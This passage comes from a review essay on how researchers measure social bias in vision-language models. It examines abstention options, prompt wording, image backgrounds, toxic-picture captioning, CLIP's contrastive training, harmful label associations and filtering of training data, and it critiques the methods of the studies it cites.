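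If the models in *Melange* had to pick a person every time, and their "unknown" answers split in the same way as the others, text would be more biased than pictures, with a surplus of stereotyped answers of roughly 71 points against 45. But Marcuzzi and colleagues measured surpluses of only 6 to 34 points, which suggests that the choices replaced by "unknown" may be much less stereotyped than the others. Running *Melange* again without the "unknown" option would measure the surpluses directly.

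*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that abstention also depends heavily on the form of the question, even without pictures. Adding "unknown" to true-or-false questions lowered accuracy by an average of 19.8 percentage points, because models abstained on many questions they had previously answered correctly. Adding unrelated words instead had a similar effect. On questions with four other options, adding "unknown" made little difference.

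*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when models answered BBQ questions in their own words, accuracy rose from 50.1 to 80.8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but fell from 79 to 66.3% for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. The researchers attribute such changes partly to how often the models abstained. Llama's change is slightly larger than the average fall in *Melange*, although it involved no pictures.

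The same problem occurs with photographs. *FairLens* (2026) tested models on questions about hiring, law and healthcare. Some models reliably chose "cannot tell" in multiple-choice questions but still reasoned from people's appearance when invited in open-ended questions to name misleading cues. A fairness ratio measures how a model uses the "unknown" option in one format, so it may not predict what the model would write in another.

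Kamruzzaman and Kim explain their result differently, suggesting that a label such as "Black man" activates stereotypes more directly than a face does. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* suggests the reverse, that a face sets off biases that an explicit label does not. Both could be right if a label triggers both the stereotype and the caution that developers have trained into the model. The model would then act on the caution when it can abstain and on the stereotype when it has to give a rating. Neither team tested its explanation. The dilemmas offer a little evidence that labels are not the full explanation, because Yang and colleagues put the written description inside the picture and the differences between groups still shrank.

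The answer options may also have contributed to the fall in *Melange*. A model might avoid choosing "the fat candidate" as the worse mayor, because that is openly insulting, but choose the same person when the option is "left". Raj and colleagues partly tested this in *VIGNETTE* by keeping the pictures but replacing the group names in the options with "the left person" and "the right person". Many groups were chosen about as often as before, but some were chosen much more or less often, and a few results changed drastically. The researchers attribute part of this to models confusing left and right. Their test did not offer "unknown" as an option, so the idea that positions make models abstain less remains a conjecture. Giving the models in *Melange* the same pictures with options such as "the man" and "the woman" would test it.

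Models may also have learned how to answer BBQ. When the benchmark came out in 2021, no model in the original study got more than 67.5% of the ambiguous questions right, and up to 77% of the errors reinforced stereotypes. In *Melange*, the text-only fairness ratio is above 0.9 for most of the larger models. These models may have become more cautious in general, or the questions may have been in their training data, whereas the pictures are new.

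Developers could easily have used BBQ in this way, as researchers have. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) trained models on 80% of a set of BBQ gender questions and tested them on the rest. *Say It Another Way* (2025) found that rewording BBQ questions changed accuracy more for ambiguous questions than for those with a clear answer. The models may have memorised the wording, but the researchers attribute the difference to the models making more errors on ambiguous questions. Familiarity with BBQ is therefore a conjecture, and it cannot explain the increase in *Edu-MMBias*, for which Li and colleagues wrote new scenarios. Comparing the pictures in *Melange* with newly written stories would show how much of the fall is due to familiarity.

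Finally, models in the politeness study had to predict somebody else's opinion. A model that avoids stereotypes when it gives its own view may still use them for this, because the question seems to call for a generalisation. The text version was also more general than the picture version, since "How would a Black man rate this?" refers to a typical member of a group, while the question about a photograph refers to one individual. This difference may partly explain the larger gaps when race was named. Kamruzzaman and Kim did not test this, but a better-matched text version would describe one particular person, for example "Daniel, a Black man who has just read this remark".

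## What the picture and the instruction contribute

The label "a Black man" gives a model only a person's race and gender. A photograph of the same man also shows his expression, clothes, posture and surroundings, and any of these can make a description more negative. An instruction that asks for an opinion of him can do the same. Researchers have to rule out the effects of these visual details and the instruction before they attribute a harsh description to bias in the model.

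Whether "lonely" is a fair description of a blind man with a white cane depends on the photograph. It is fair if he is frowning at a dark, empty bus stop, but a stereotype if he is laughing with friends. The written phrase "a blind man" conveys no mood, so a model that completes it with "lonely" must have added the loneliness itself.

In *BiasDora*, Raj and colleagues subtracted the words in neutral descriptions to separate what the picture shows from what the describing model adds, but this works better for objects than for moods. A neutral description would include "street" but probably not "despair", even if the image generator had drawn a man in obvious despair. The method would then attribute "despair" to the describing model.

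### Pictures that are gloomier than their prompts

Many bias tests use computer-generated pictures, which may be more negative than the words that produced them. Mehta and Buntain (2024), in *Generating Fearful Images*, tested this on about 5,000 pictures that people had made with Stable Diffusion. They trained an image classifier on 118,102 pictures, each labelled with one of eight emotions, then used it to label the generated pictures and a text classifier to label the prompts. They repeated the comparison with new pictures that GPT-4o generated from 200 prompts. The last row of the table gives the total of their figures for fear, anger, sadness and disgust.

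| Emotion | Stable Diffusion pictures | Their prompts | GPT-4o pictures | Their prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 33% | 5% | 38% | 6% |
| Excitement | 7% | 43% | 6% | 43% |
| All four negative emotions | 54% | 20% | 55% | 22% |

The size of the difference depends on the classifiers. When Mehta and Buntain ran a second text classifier on the Stable Diffusion prompts, it labelled 40% of them negative, which cuts the gap from 34 percentage points to 14. Fear was still much rarer in the prompts, at 10%.

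The image classifier also had no "neutral" label, so it had to assign an emotion even to a picture of an empty chair. Mehta and Buntain checked 200 of its labels and accepted 86%, but a person who sees the label "fear" next to an ambiguous picture may agree too easily. Running the classifier on ordinary photographs would show how often it chooses fear when there is little emotion to detect.

The prompts covered whatever users wanted to see, so the study does not show that generators draw some social groups more gloomily than others. A generator that makes every picture gloomier to the same degree may make all the descriptions more negative without changing the gap between groups. A gap could appear if the generator puts a disabled person on a bleak street and everyone else on a sunny one. Xu and colleagues' experts found something similar, judging about a third of the generated pictures of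 blind people and people with dwarfism to be harmful.

A gloomy picture does not always lead to a gloomy text, either. Mehta and Buntain also tried to detect a picture's emotion from a caption alone. Their image classifier had an F1 score of 0.73, but a text classifier that read captions by BLIP-2, an early vision-language model, scored only 0.22. Captions by GPT-4o did about as badly on a sample of 200 pictures, even though the researchers had asked for captions that would help identify the emotion. Part of the drop comes from mismatched labels, since the text classifier had no category for awe or contentment. Still, much of a picture's mood seems to be lost when a model describes it. Descriptions might keep more of the mood if the instruction asked for feelings, as one of the four instructions in *BiasDora* did.

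### Backgrounds that differ between groups

Real photographs avoid the quirks of image generators but have a problem of their own, which is that people from different groups appear in different places. The average toxicity of the descriptions of group A is

average(A) = Σₛ P(s | A) · t(A, s)

P(s | A) is the share of group A's photographs that show setting s, and t(A, s) is the average toxicity of the descriptions of its members in that setting. Suppose a model's descriptions have an average toxicity of 0.30 for anyone in a boxing ring and 0.05 for anyone in an office. If 40% of group A's photographs and 10% of group B's show a boxing ring, and the rest show offices, the overall averages are 0.15 for group A and 0.075 for group B. Group A's average is twice as high even though the two groups have the same average in each setting.

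The difference can still cause harm. If web photographs show group A in boxing rings more often, its members will get more toxic descriptions in practice. The remedy would be to change how the model describes boxing, since training it to ignore race would have no effect.

In *VISBIAS*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) used 700 photographs from Google Images, ten for each combination of two genders, five racial groups and seven occupations. They had each model describe every photograph 16 times, then looked for words that it used unusually often for one group. Some of these words make sense only as names of things in the photographs. "Statue", "justice" and "dessert" were typical of descriptions of Asian people, "pasta" and "seafood" of White people, and "bakery" and "bridge" of Hispanic people. With so few photographs in each combination, a single picture of a lawyer beside a statue of Justice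 can add 16 mentions of the statue. The method cannot distinguish such accidents from associations the model has learned.

Matched sets, like those that Howard and colleagues used, solve most of this problem by showing each group in the same settings. The difference between groups A and B then becomes

difference = Σₛ P(s) · [t(A, s) − t(B, s)]

The share of each setting, P(s), is now the same for both groups, so the boxing ring can no longer create a gap by itself, but it can still affect the size of one. BakLLaVA, one of the five open models, gave keywords for people's characteristics. The toxicity of these keywords varied most between groups for jobs such as special education teacher, boxer, swimmer and labourer, and little for bankers, secretaries and tennis players. A study of bankers would therefore find less bias in BakLLaVA than a study of boxers.

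Matching also controls only for what the image generator keeps constant. If Stable Diffusion gives the tattooed man a scowl, a model that calls him "aggressive" could be reacting to the scowl. Researchers could use an emotion classifier like the one Mehta and Buntain trained to test whether the emotions within a set change with the group.

Real and generated pictures have different flaws, so a result that appears with both is more convincing. When Howard and colleagues used real photographs, the 90th percentile of toxicity in LLaVA-7b's keywords was 0.17 for Black men and women and between 0.10 and 0.12 for the other groups. Backgrounds could differ between those photographs, but pictures of Black people were also overrepresented among those that produced the most toxic text in the matched sets of generated pictures, where the backgrounds were nearly the same. Differences in background are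 therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

### Violent, bloody and pornographic pictures

A picture's effect should be easiest to see when its content is extreme. In the 2023 study *ToViLaG*, Wang and colleagues gave captioning models 21,559 pornographic, bloody or violent pictures. The violent ones came from a collection of protest photographs. Each model wrote ten captions per picture. The table gives each model's toxicity probability, which is the share of pictures with at least one toxic caption.

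| Model | Pictures with a toxic caption |
|---|---|
| CLIP-ViL | 0.74% |
| VinVL | 2.06% |
| OFA | 3.41% |
| GIT | 11.57% |
| GRIT | 12.79% |
| LLaVA | 29.25% |
| BLIP | 32.51% |
| BLIP-2, further trained on everyday captions | 37.61% |
| BLIP-2 | 40.41% |

These models are now only of historical interest. Toxicity probability doesn't measure how many of a picture's captions are toxic, so anywhere from 4% to 40% of BLIP-2's captions could have been toxic.

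All the models received the same pictures, yet the highest toxicity rate is more than 50 times the lowest, so the picture alone doesn't determine how toxic the caption is. The rates may differ because some models use politer language or because some write vaguer captions. A model that captions a pornographic photograph as "a woman on a bed" will get a low score whether it is avoiding explicit language or has failed to recognise what the photograph shows.

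The table also mixes accurate descriptions with abuse. "A man with blood on his face is lying in the road" describes something unpleasant, while "some drunk idiot is bleeding in the road" insults the victim and invents a reason for his injuries. Perspective may give both a raised score. The overlap is worse for pornographic pictures because Wang and colleagues counted sexual content as a form of toxicity. A plain description of such a picture may be toxic by that definition without insulting anyone.

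Their own dataset suggests a way to separate the two. To build it, they had GIT write captions for toxic pictures and kept those that matched the picture well but that Perspective did not rate as toxic. They ended up with 10,000 such captions for 4,349 pictures, so a relevant description of a toxic picture can pass the classifier. These captions could serve as a baseline:

added toxicity = score of the model's caption − score of a plain, accurate caption

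A result near zero would mean that the model had only described what was in the picture. The test should also include ordinary photographs, because a test with only toxic pictures can't show how much toxicity they caused.

*REVAL* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 later models on the same three kinds of content. Its toxicity score runs from 0 to 100, and higher is better. Two versions of BLIP-2 scored 62.82 and 66.71. Newer models did much better, with LLaVA-1.5-7B at 81.34, GPT-4o at 92.37 and Microsoft's open model Phi-3-Vision at 94.35. *REVAL* concludes that current models are good at avoiding toxicity.

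However, they describe the test as measuring whether a model refuses to respond to such content. A model would then do well if it declined to describe a bloody accident, but might not if it described the accident calmly and accurately. The scores are therefore better evidence of caution than of how politely models describe unpleasant pictures, and cannot be converted into the percentages from *ToViLaG*.

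Accuracy does not guarantee fairness with ordinary pictures either. In *Bias in the Picture*, Narayanan, Khazaie and Raza (2025) asked 15 models 1,343 questions about news photographs. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for bias and for faithfulness to the picture. Phi-4 had the highest faithfulness score, 81.67, but also one of the highest bias scores, 17.10. Qwen2.5-VL had the lowest bias score, 9.46, with a faithfulness score of 68.98.

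Across the 15 models, the published averages for faithfulness and bias correlate at about 0.5, so the more faithful models tended to be more biased. With only 15 models, this is weak evidence, and the judge may have biases of its own. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5-VL avoids bias partly by mentioning people's characteristics less, which also makes its answers less informative. Their results tables include no answers given without a picture, so the tables cannot support their conclusion that visual context systematically shifts models' answers.

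### What the model is asked to say

With the same model and pictures, changing the instruction makes a large difference. In their five main instructions, Howard and colleagues asked for a detailed description of the image, a backstory for the person, a self-description in the person's voice, five keywords for the person's characteristics, and five keywords for their personality traits. In further instructions, they asked for keywords about qualities such as trustworthiness and work ethic. None of the instructions mentioned race, gender or physique.

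The table gives the 90th percentile of MaxToxicity, the gap in toxicity within a set, for people who differed in physique and gender.

| Model | Description | Characteristics | Personality | Trustworthiness | Work ethic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| LLaVA-13b | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| LLaVA-7b | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
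| LLaVA-Gemma | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Every model except GPT-4o had a small gap when it described the image and a gap at least three times as large when it listed characteristics. The gaps for backstories and self-descriptions were mostly in between, at 0.10 to 0.23. GPT-4o, which the researchers tested on a smaller sample, had a gap of 0.08 for descriptions and 0.18 for characteristics.

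Some of this comes from the format. An instruction to describe the image lets the model write mostly about the kitchen, while a request for five keywords about a person does not. But the prompts in the last four columns are all for five keywords, and LLaVA-13b's values still range from 0.10 to 0.39. The format cannot explain that range, so the subject of the question must also matter.

The personality column also helps to separate insults from words about the body, such as "overweight", because those words do not answer a question about personality. For LLaVA-13b, the 90th percentile of the gap in Perspective's insult score fell from 0.37 for characteristics to 0.06 for personality, which is consistent with most of the 0.37 coming from words about the body. For BakLLaVA, it rose from 0.36 to 0.51, so that model seems to have insulted people's character.

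One instruction asked how Americans see people like the person in the picture, and told the model to leave out its own beliefs. The gap was smaller than for the plain question about characteristics in three of the five models, and in LLaVA-13b it was less than half as large, at 0.18. A harmless-looking question can evidently produce a larger gap than an open request for other people's prejudices.

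The instruction made less difference to flirtation, for which the average gap in LLaVA-7b rose only from 0.31 for descriptions to 0.39 for characteristics.

The choice of instruction can decide whether pictures seem to increase or reduce bias. When both models are asked for keywords, LLaVA-13b has a gap of 0.39 and its language model has a gap of 0.23, so pictures seem to increase bias. But when LLaVA-13b is asked for full descriptions of the pictures, its gap is 0.08. Comparing that with the language model's 0.23 for keywords would suggest that pictures make the output much fairer. *BiasDora* made this second kind of comparison.

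### Direct questions and everyday tasks

Huang and colleagues also compared direct questions with tasks that might reveal bias indirectly. The direct questions were about the income, education, politics and religion of the person in a photograph, with no option for "cannot tell". GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused almost every time, while Llama 3.2 and LLaVA answered. LLaVA consistently guessed higher incomes for men than for women and chose people's religions according to their ethnicity.

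The same models were willing to compare two people. The researchers showed them 70 pairs of people with the same occupation and asked whether the first was more educated, or earned more, than the second. They then reversed the question. A model picked one person if its two answers differed, and favoured neither if it answered "no" both times. GPT-4o never picked anyone. LLaVA picked someone in 21.4% of pairs for education but in none for income, and Llama did in 11.4% for income and 1.4% for education. The photographs were unmatched, so a choice could reflect a better suit as easily as race or gender.

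When the models were asked only to describe the photographs, their descriptions were mostly positive in tone. VADER's positive scores for the different groups ranged from 12.7 to 23.1 across the five models, and its negative scores from 1.1 to 3.2. GPT-4o's negative scores differed by no more than 0.4 between racial groups. These scores are good evidence that models don't generally describe people negatively, at least in photographs of people with jobs such as doctor, cook and firefighter.

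The descriptions could still contain stereotypes. Huang and colleagues counted words from a published list of stereotypes for each group and found 8.29 per thousand words in GPT-4o's descriptions of Black people, compared with 0.71 for Hispanic people. But each group had a different list, and a longer list or one with more common words would produce a higher rate. Some of the words may also have been accurate, as "athletic" would be for a basketball player.

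In the last task, models filled in a form with 20 items such as occupation, religion and personality type. Five answers, chosen at random, were already filled in, and the user invited the model to guess the rest. The models often made rigid connections, for example between Asian people and Buddhism. They received the form as an image of text that showed no person, so the task reveals little about how models react to people's appearance. The invitation to guess also encouraged them to rely on stereotypes.

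Some of the connections may also be due to chance. Each model filled in only 400 forms, and the researchers excluded only combinations that occurred once, so an apparent connection could be based on just two forms.

Huang and colleagues conclude that bias is modest in direct questions and stronger in descriptions and forms. This seems to conflict with Howard and colleagues, who found the smallest gaps in descriptions, but the two studies measured bias differently. Huang and colleagues used a different measure for each task and made direct questions look less biased by counting refusals as unbiased. Howard and colleagues applied one measure to every instruction, so their ranking of the instructions is more reliable. That measure covers only toxicity, though, and can miss other differences, such as descriptions that mention a man's suit and a woman's hair.

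### Instructions to be fair

If the wording of a request can widen the gap between groups, adding a sentence might also narrow it. Howard and colleagues tried five such sentences with the question about characteristics. The first row below gives the 90th percentile of MaxToxicity for physique and gender without an added sentence, and the other rows show how much each sentence changed it. "Those traits" are race, gender, age, body type and other physical characteristics.

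| Added sentence | BakLLaVA | InstructBLIP | LLaVA-13b | LLaVA-7b | LLaVA-Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| People should not be judged on those traits (before the question) | −0.07 | +0.05 | −0.07 | −0.09 | +0.03 |
| Please avoid stereotyping and offensive language | +0.03 | −0.07 | −0.07 | −0.03 | +0.09 |
| Do not use offensive or stereotypical language | +0.02 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.04 | +0.08 |
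| Do not base your judgement on those traits | −0.01 | −0.16 | −0.21 | −0.19 | +0.08 |
| Please be mindful that people should not be judged on those traits (after the question) | 0.00 | +0.03 | −0.15 | −0.11 | +0.06 |

The instruction not to base a judgement on those traits roughly halved the gap in three models. The picture, the question and the model's parameters were unchanged, so much of the original gap depended on how the model interpreted the request. The two sentences about offensive language had less effect, perhaps because they prohibit certain words without telling the model what to ignore.

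Nine of the 25 combinations widened the gap, including all five for LLaVA-Gemma. The researchers suggest that this model, the smallest of the five, may be too weak to follow several instructions at once. That could explain why the sentences did not narrow the gap, but not why they widened it. Chance is an unlikely explanation because each figure summarises about 15,000 gaps.

Howard and colleagues also tested the first sentence with other questions. In BakLLaVA, it reduced the gap from 0.49 to 0.19 for personality and from 0.50 to 0.10 for trustworthiness, but raised it from 0.10 to 0.15 for descriptions. The increase may occur because the sentence mentions race, age and body type, which leads the model to mention them too when it would otherwise have described the kitchen. Counting how often the descriptions refer to a person's body or race, with and without the sentence, would test this.

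A smaller gap is also not always an improvement. A model can narrow the gap by giving everyone the keywords "professional, focused, dedicated", which are inoffensive but don't describe the person in the picture. The researchers measured how much the added sentences changed toxicity, but did not report whether the answers remained accurate or useful.

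## What the image encoder and its training data contribute

Instructions to be fair narrowed the gaps between groups in some of the models that Howard and colleagues tested, but did not close them. The image encoder could cause part of the remaining gaps. If it maps one group's faces to vectors similar to those for unpleasant things, the language model receives a negative cue before it generates any text.

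### How an encoder learns from web captions

Many vision-language models use the image encoder from CLIP or one of its successors. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of pictures and text that they collected from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). They searched for text containing any of 500,000 terms, such as common words and the titles of Wikipedia articles, and kept up to 20,000 pairs per term. The text was whatever accompanied the picture online, including descriptions and comments.

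CLIP consists of two encoders, one for pictures and one for text. At each step of training, they turn 32,768 pictures and their captions into vectors. Training then makes each picture's vector more similar to that of its own caption and less similar to those of the other 32,767, which is why researchers call it contrastive. *VeCLIP* (2023) gives the loss for the pictures, shown here in simplified notation:

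L = −Σᵢ ln [exp(s(xᵢ, tᵢ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(xᵢ, tₖ)/τ)]

Here s(xᵢ, tₖ) is the cosine similarity between the vectors for picture i and caption k. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is highest when the vectors point in the same direction. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct caption for a picture, and the loss falls as this probability rises. A second loss uses the probability of the correct picture for each caption, and training minimises the average of the two losses.

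The temperature τ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the probabilities of captions. CLIP learns it during training, but Radford and colleagues did not let it fall below 0.01. At that value, a caption with a similarity of 0.30 is about 22,000 times as probable as one with 0.20.

The loss treats an insulting caption the same way as an accurate one. If photographs of bearded men often appear online with reports of arrests, training moves the vectors of those photographs towards words about crime. A new photograph of a bearded man then gets a similar vector, even if he has never been arrested. For a model that fitted unlimited data perfectly, the similarity would be

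s(x, t) = τ · ln [P(t | x) / P(t)] + constant

P(t | x) is the probability that picture x comes with caption t, and P(t) is how common the caption is overall. Suppose a caption about crime is three times as common with one kind of face as it is overall, so that P(t | x)/P(t) is 3. The similarity then rises by the temperature times the natural logarithm of that ratio. At a temperature of 0.01, the increase is 0.01 × ln 3, or about 0.011, which is small but triples the caption's probability. Real encoders only approximate this formula, but it shows how an encoder can place one face nearer to "criminal" than another without a language model.

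Newer encoders are trained differently, but this mechanism remains. SigLIP 2 (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) learns to decide separately for each picture and caption whether they belong together, and it also learns from writing captions. Its training data contain 10 billion images, which the developers filtered to reduce imbalances in how often groups appear and what they appear with. They report that fairness improved, but any word that often accompanies a certain kind of face still helps the model match a picture to its caption.

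### Faces and pleasant words

Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, measured such associations in two versions of CLIP and in BLIP-2. They started with 597 photographs of people who had stated their own race and gender, blended faces within each group to get more, and used 1,000 for each of six groups. The words came from a list of about 20,000 that people had rated for pleasantness, and the researchers put each into neutral sentences such as "This is the word happy". The score for a face w is

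d = [average cos(w, a) − average cos(w, b)] / SD

The first average is the face's similarity to the sentences with the 25 most pleasant words, and the second is its similarity to those with the 25 most unpleasant. SD is the standard deviation of all these similarities. A face with an average similarity of 0.22 to the pleasant sentences and 0.24 to the unpleasant ones scores −1 if the standard deviation is 0.02.

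Black women had the most negative associations, at −1.43, followed by Black men at −1.31. White men scored 0.44, White women 0.45 and Asian women 1.21. These scores are standardised, so they rank the groups but do not show how large the differences are. Standardising would spread the scores out like this even if all six groups had nearly the same associations. The scores also combine the test on faces with a second test, which matched written labels such as "Black Woman" with pleasant and unpleasant pictures.

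Ghate and colleagues then tested whether the associations predict what the models retrieve. For each face, a model picked the 500 most similar sentences from the full list, and they averaged the pleasantness ratings of the words in those sentences. The correlation between this average and the face's association score was 0.81. Across all 114 analyses, which include retrieving pictures from words and some baseline tests, the correlation was 0.83. For White women's faces, it was 0.78 in the smaller version of CLIP and 0.88 in the larger one.

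A high correlation is unsurprising, because both measures use the same vectors and the same cosine similarity. A face closer to the 25 most pleasant words than to the 25 most unpleasant ones will probably be close to other pleasant words too. Ghate and colleagues reply that the link is not trivial, because its strength varies between groups. When BLIP-2 retrieved pictures from written labels, for example, the correlation was 0.86 for White women but 0.51 for Asian men. They acknowledge that their design does not fully establish causality.

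The correlations are calculated within each group, for example among Black women's faces. They show that faces with more negative vectors tend to retrieve more negative words, but they do not measure the gap between groups. Retrieval only selects from existing sentences, so the study does not show what a language model would write about the same faces.

A larger study with the same first author suggests that these associations vary between encoders. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) tested 131 CLIP-type models. When they matched faces with words, the results for race and age on average reversed the human bias they expected, with African American faces closer to pleasant words than European American ones. The two studies used different photographs, words and models, any of which could explain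 the disagreement. Contrastive training therefore does not always produce a negative association with Black faces.

### People labelled as animals

Some encoders make the much worse mistake of matching a person's face with a harmful label. *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models* (Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested several versions of CLIP and BLIP-2 on faces cropped from videos. The models compared each face with the names of 1,000 categories of animals and objects, plus "people" and "face". Twenty of the labels counted as harmful when applied to a person: 18 kinds of primate, "pig" and "cockroach". The choice of labels drew on *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (2022), which also treats labels related to crime as harmful.

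A result counted as harmful if at least three of a model's five best-matching labels were on the list. On average, this happened for 72.9% of faces with the darkest skin tone and 21.6% of those with lighter skin. For BLIP-2, the figures were 44.5% and 6.7%. Hazirbas and colleagues describe people with darker skin as four to seven times more likely to be harmfully classified, although these percentages give ratios of 3.4 and 6.6. BLIP-2 has the higher ratio but the smaller difference (38 percentage points compared with 51), so which result is worse depends on the measure.

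The test itself partly explains the high rates. Only two labels properly describe a face, so at least three of the top five must be wrong or refer to something the person is wearing. A model could rank "people" and "face" first, fill the other three places with monkeys because they also have faces, and still count as harmful. This inflates the rates for everyone but does not explain why they are so much higher for people with darker skin. Differences in lighting or cameras might explain part of that gap, since the people came from several countries.

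Larger CLIP models did not assign harmful labels consistently more or less often than smaller ones, but they assigned these labels with more confidence. BLIP-2 outperformed CLIP on standard tests but had a higher ratio of harmful-label rates between skin tones. The results for gender were less consistent than those for skin tone. One version of CLIP gave harmful labels to 57.5% of women and 27.5% of men, while BLIP-2 gave them to 33.6% of women and 45.7% of men.

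These encoders are old, and they had to choose from a list. A vision-language model describing the same face can write "a smiling man", so the percentages are weak evidence of how often it would write an insult.

### What the captions contain

OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so researchers study public collections. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) examined a collection of about 400 million image-caption pairs that others have used to train CLIP models. They summarise earlier audits by Birhane and colleagues, who found hateful text in the captions of this collection and its larger successor. Birhane and colleagues also reported that training on larger datasets can make models more likely to label Black and Latino men as criminals.

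Girrbach and colleagues used software to find people in the pictures and classify the apparent gender and race of about 200 million of them. On a sample of 648 pictures, the software's race labels matched human labels almost as closely as two people's labels matched each other (a kappa of 0.64 compared with 0.65). The researchers then searched for captions containing any of 63 crime-related words. The table shows how each group's share of the pictures with these captions differs from its share of the whole collection.

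| Group | Change in share with crime words |
|---|---|
| Middle Eastern people | +206% |
| Men | +57% |
| Black people | +51% |
| Southeast Asian people | +20% |
| Latino people | +19% |
| South Asian people | +13% |
| White people | −22% |
| East Asian people | −22% |

Among captions with positive or negative sentiment, 33% of those with men and 21% of those with women were negative. The figure for Middle Eastern people was 40%, the highest of any racial group. These figures do not show how often captions accuse anyone, since a caption about a murder may well describe the victim or a police officer. But contrastive training brings the face and the crime word closer together whatever the person's role.

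Ghate and colleagues tested six groups for pleasant and unpleasant associations but did not include Middle Eastern people, so they may have missed the group with the most negative captions.

To find out whether models learn such patterns, Girrbach and colleagues compared the data with CLIP models trained on them. For each of 2,261 social roles, such as "sailor", they calculated the share of women among the pictures captioned with that word. They then measured whether the trained model placed the word closer to pictures of women or of men. In one version of CLIP, a straight line accounted for 57 to 71% of the variation between roles, depending on the test pictures. In theory, a model that fit its training data perfectly would produce a curve, because similarity depends on the logarithm of a ratio. Curves did fit slightly better, by one to three percentage points.

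The 60 or 70% figure describes how well one simple count predicts differences between roles. It does not divide the bias between the data and the model's design, because some of the remaining variation may also come from indirect patterns in the data, such as a word often appearing alongside another word linked to women. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who were not White.

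In the comparison of 131 models, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues found that the choice of training dataset predicted a model's associations, while architecture, parameter count and dataset size had no significant effect. Associations were weakest in the reference dataset, whose creators had replaced people's names with "person", and strongest where a neural network had selected the image-text pairs for quality.

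They conclude that filtering for quality tends to increase bias. But eight of their 26 tests compare flowers with insects or musical instruments with weapons, and the main analysis combines these with the tests on people. An encoder that has simply learned more about the world will associate flowers more strongly than insects with pleasantness, and so get a higher bias score. Repeating the analysis with only the tests on people would show whether filtering also strengthens prejudice.

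### Removing toxic pairs from LLaVA's data

If harmful pairs lead to harmful descriptions, removing them should help. Kanjula, Guthikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Toxicity in Image-Text Pretraining Datasets*, tried this with 558,000 pairs used to pretrain a later version of LLaVA. They checked the pictures and captions separately:

1. LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained to judge whether pictures are safe, flagged 7,600 of them in categories such as violence, nudity and hate.
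2. Command R+, a language model, read LlavaGuard's written explanations and confirmed 7,111 of these.
3. Toxic-BERT, a text classifier trained on Jigsaw comments, flagged 892 captions with more than 80% confidence.

Together, these steps identified 7,531 pairs, or 1.3% of the dataset, and the researchers removed them all. Based on the totals, only 472 pairs can have had both a flagged picture and a flagged caption. The other 6,639 flagged pictures had captions that passed the classifier.

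Those 6,639 pairs may have been useful. A violent photograph with an inoffensive caption shows the model how to describe something unpleasant without being rude. Removing such pairs could make the model worse at this, although it would also stop the model from learning from violent or pornographic pictures.

Kanjula and colleagues did not report retraining LLaVA on the filtered data and left its evaluation to future work. They did not have people check the pairs the software flagged. The study therefore shows that the dataset contained some toxic material, but not that removing it changes what the model writes. Any effect might be small, because the standard LLaVA recipe trains only the connector at this stage. The encoder and the language model have already learned from much larger datasets, which the filter was not applied to.

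### Encoder or language model?

The tests of associations and harmful labels use an encoder's own text component to compare pictures with text. LLaVA replaces that component with a separate language model. A negative association in CLIP may not carry over to LLaVA, and even if it does, text-based safety training may keep the language model from expressing it.

The image encoder and the language model can also produce a bias together. Suppose a model calls a man "dangerous" only if the encoder signals that he is Black and the language model links Black men with danger. Correcting either part would remove the insult, so each could be said to cause 100% of the bias. Percentages from experiments that change one part at a time are therefore not shares of a total, and they can add up to more than 100%.

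*Images Speak Louder than Words* (Weng, Gao and colleagues, 2024) measures how much more often GLIP, a model that finds objects in pictures, wrongly detects an object such as a handbag in pictures of one gender than in pictures of the other. Hiding the people in the pictures reduced this bias by 33% on one dataset and 13% on another. Replacing "man" and "woman" with "person" in the text reduced it by 15% and 6%. The picture had more influence in this test, but the comparison was uneven because hiding a person also removes their clothes and posture, while the text was a list of objects with little gender information to remove. GLIP also does not write descriptions, so the result may not apply to models that do.

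In *Freeze and Reveal*, Kavuri, Karanam and colleagues (2025) retrained one part of a model at a time on examples that contradict gender stereotypes, keeping the other frozen. They tested how accurately CLIP and PaliGemma 2, a vision-language model from Google, identified people's gender in pictures of workers. The results below are for pictures with two people, and the gap is the difference between a model's accuracy for men and for women.

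| Part retrained | CLIP accuracy | CLIP gap | PaliGemma 2 accuracy | PaliGemma 2 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Text part | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| Image encoder | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.81 | 0.10 |

Kavuri and colleagues conclude that the image encoder is the more biased part of CLIP, while the language model is the more biased part of PaliGemma 2. The results could also mean that some parts are easier to retrain than others. PaliGemma 2's language model has 2.5 billion parameters and its image encoder has 0.5 billion, and they use this difference to explain the result.

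For pictures showing one person, retraining PaliGemma 2's encoder reduced the gap between how well the model recognised men and women from 0.33 to 0.03. But accuracy fell from 0.63 to 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

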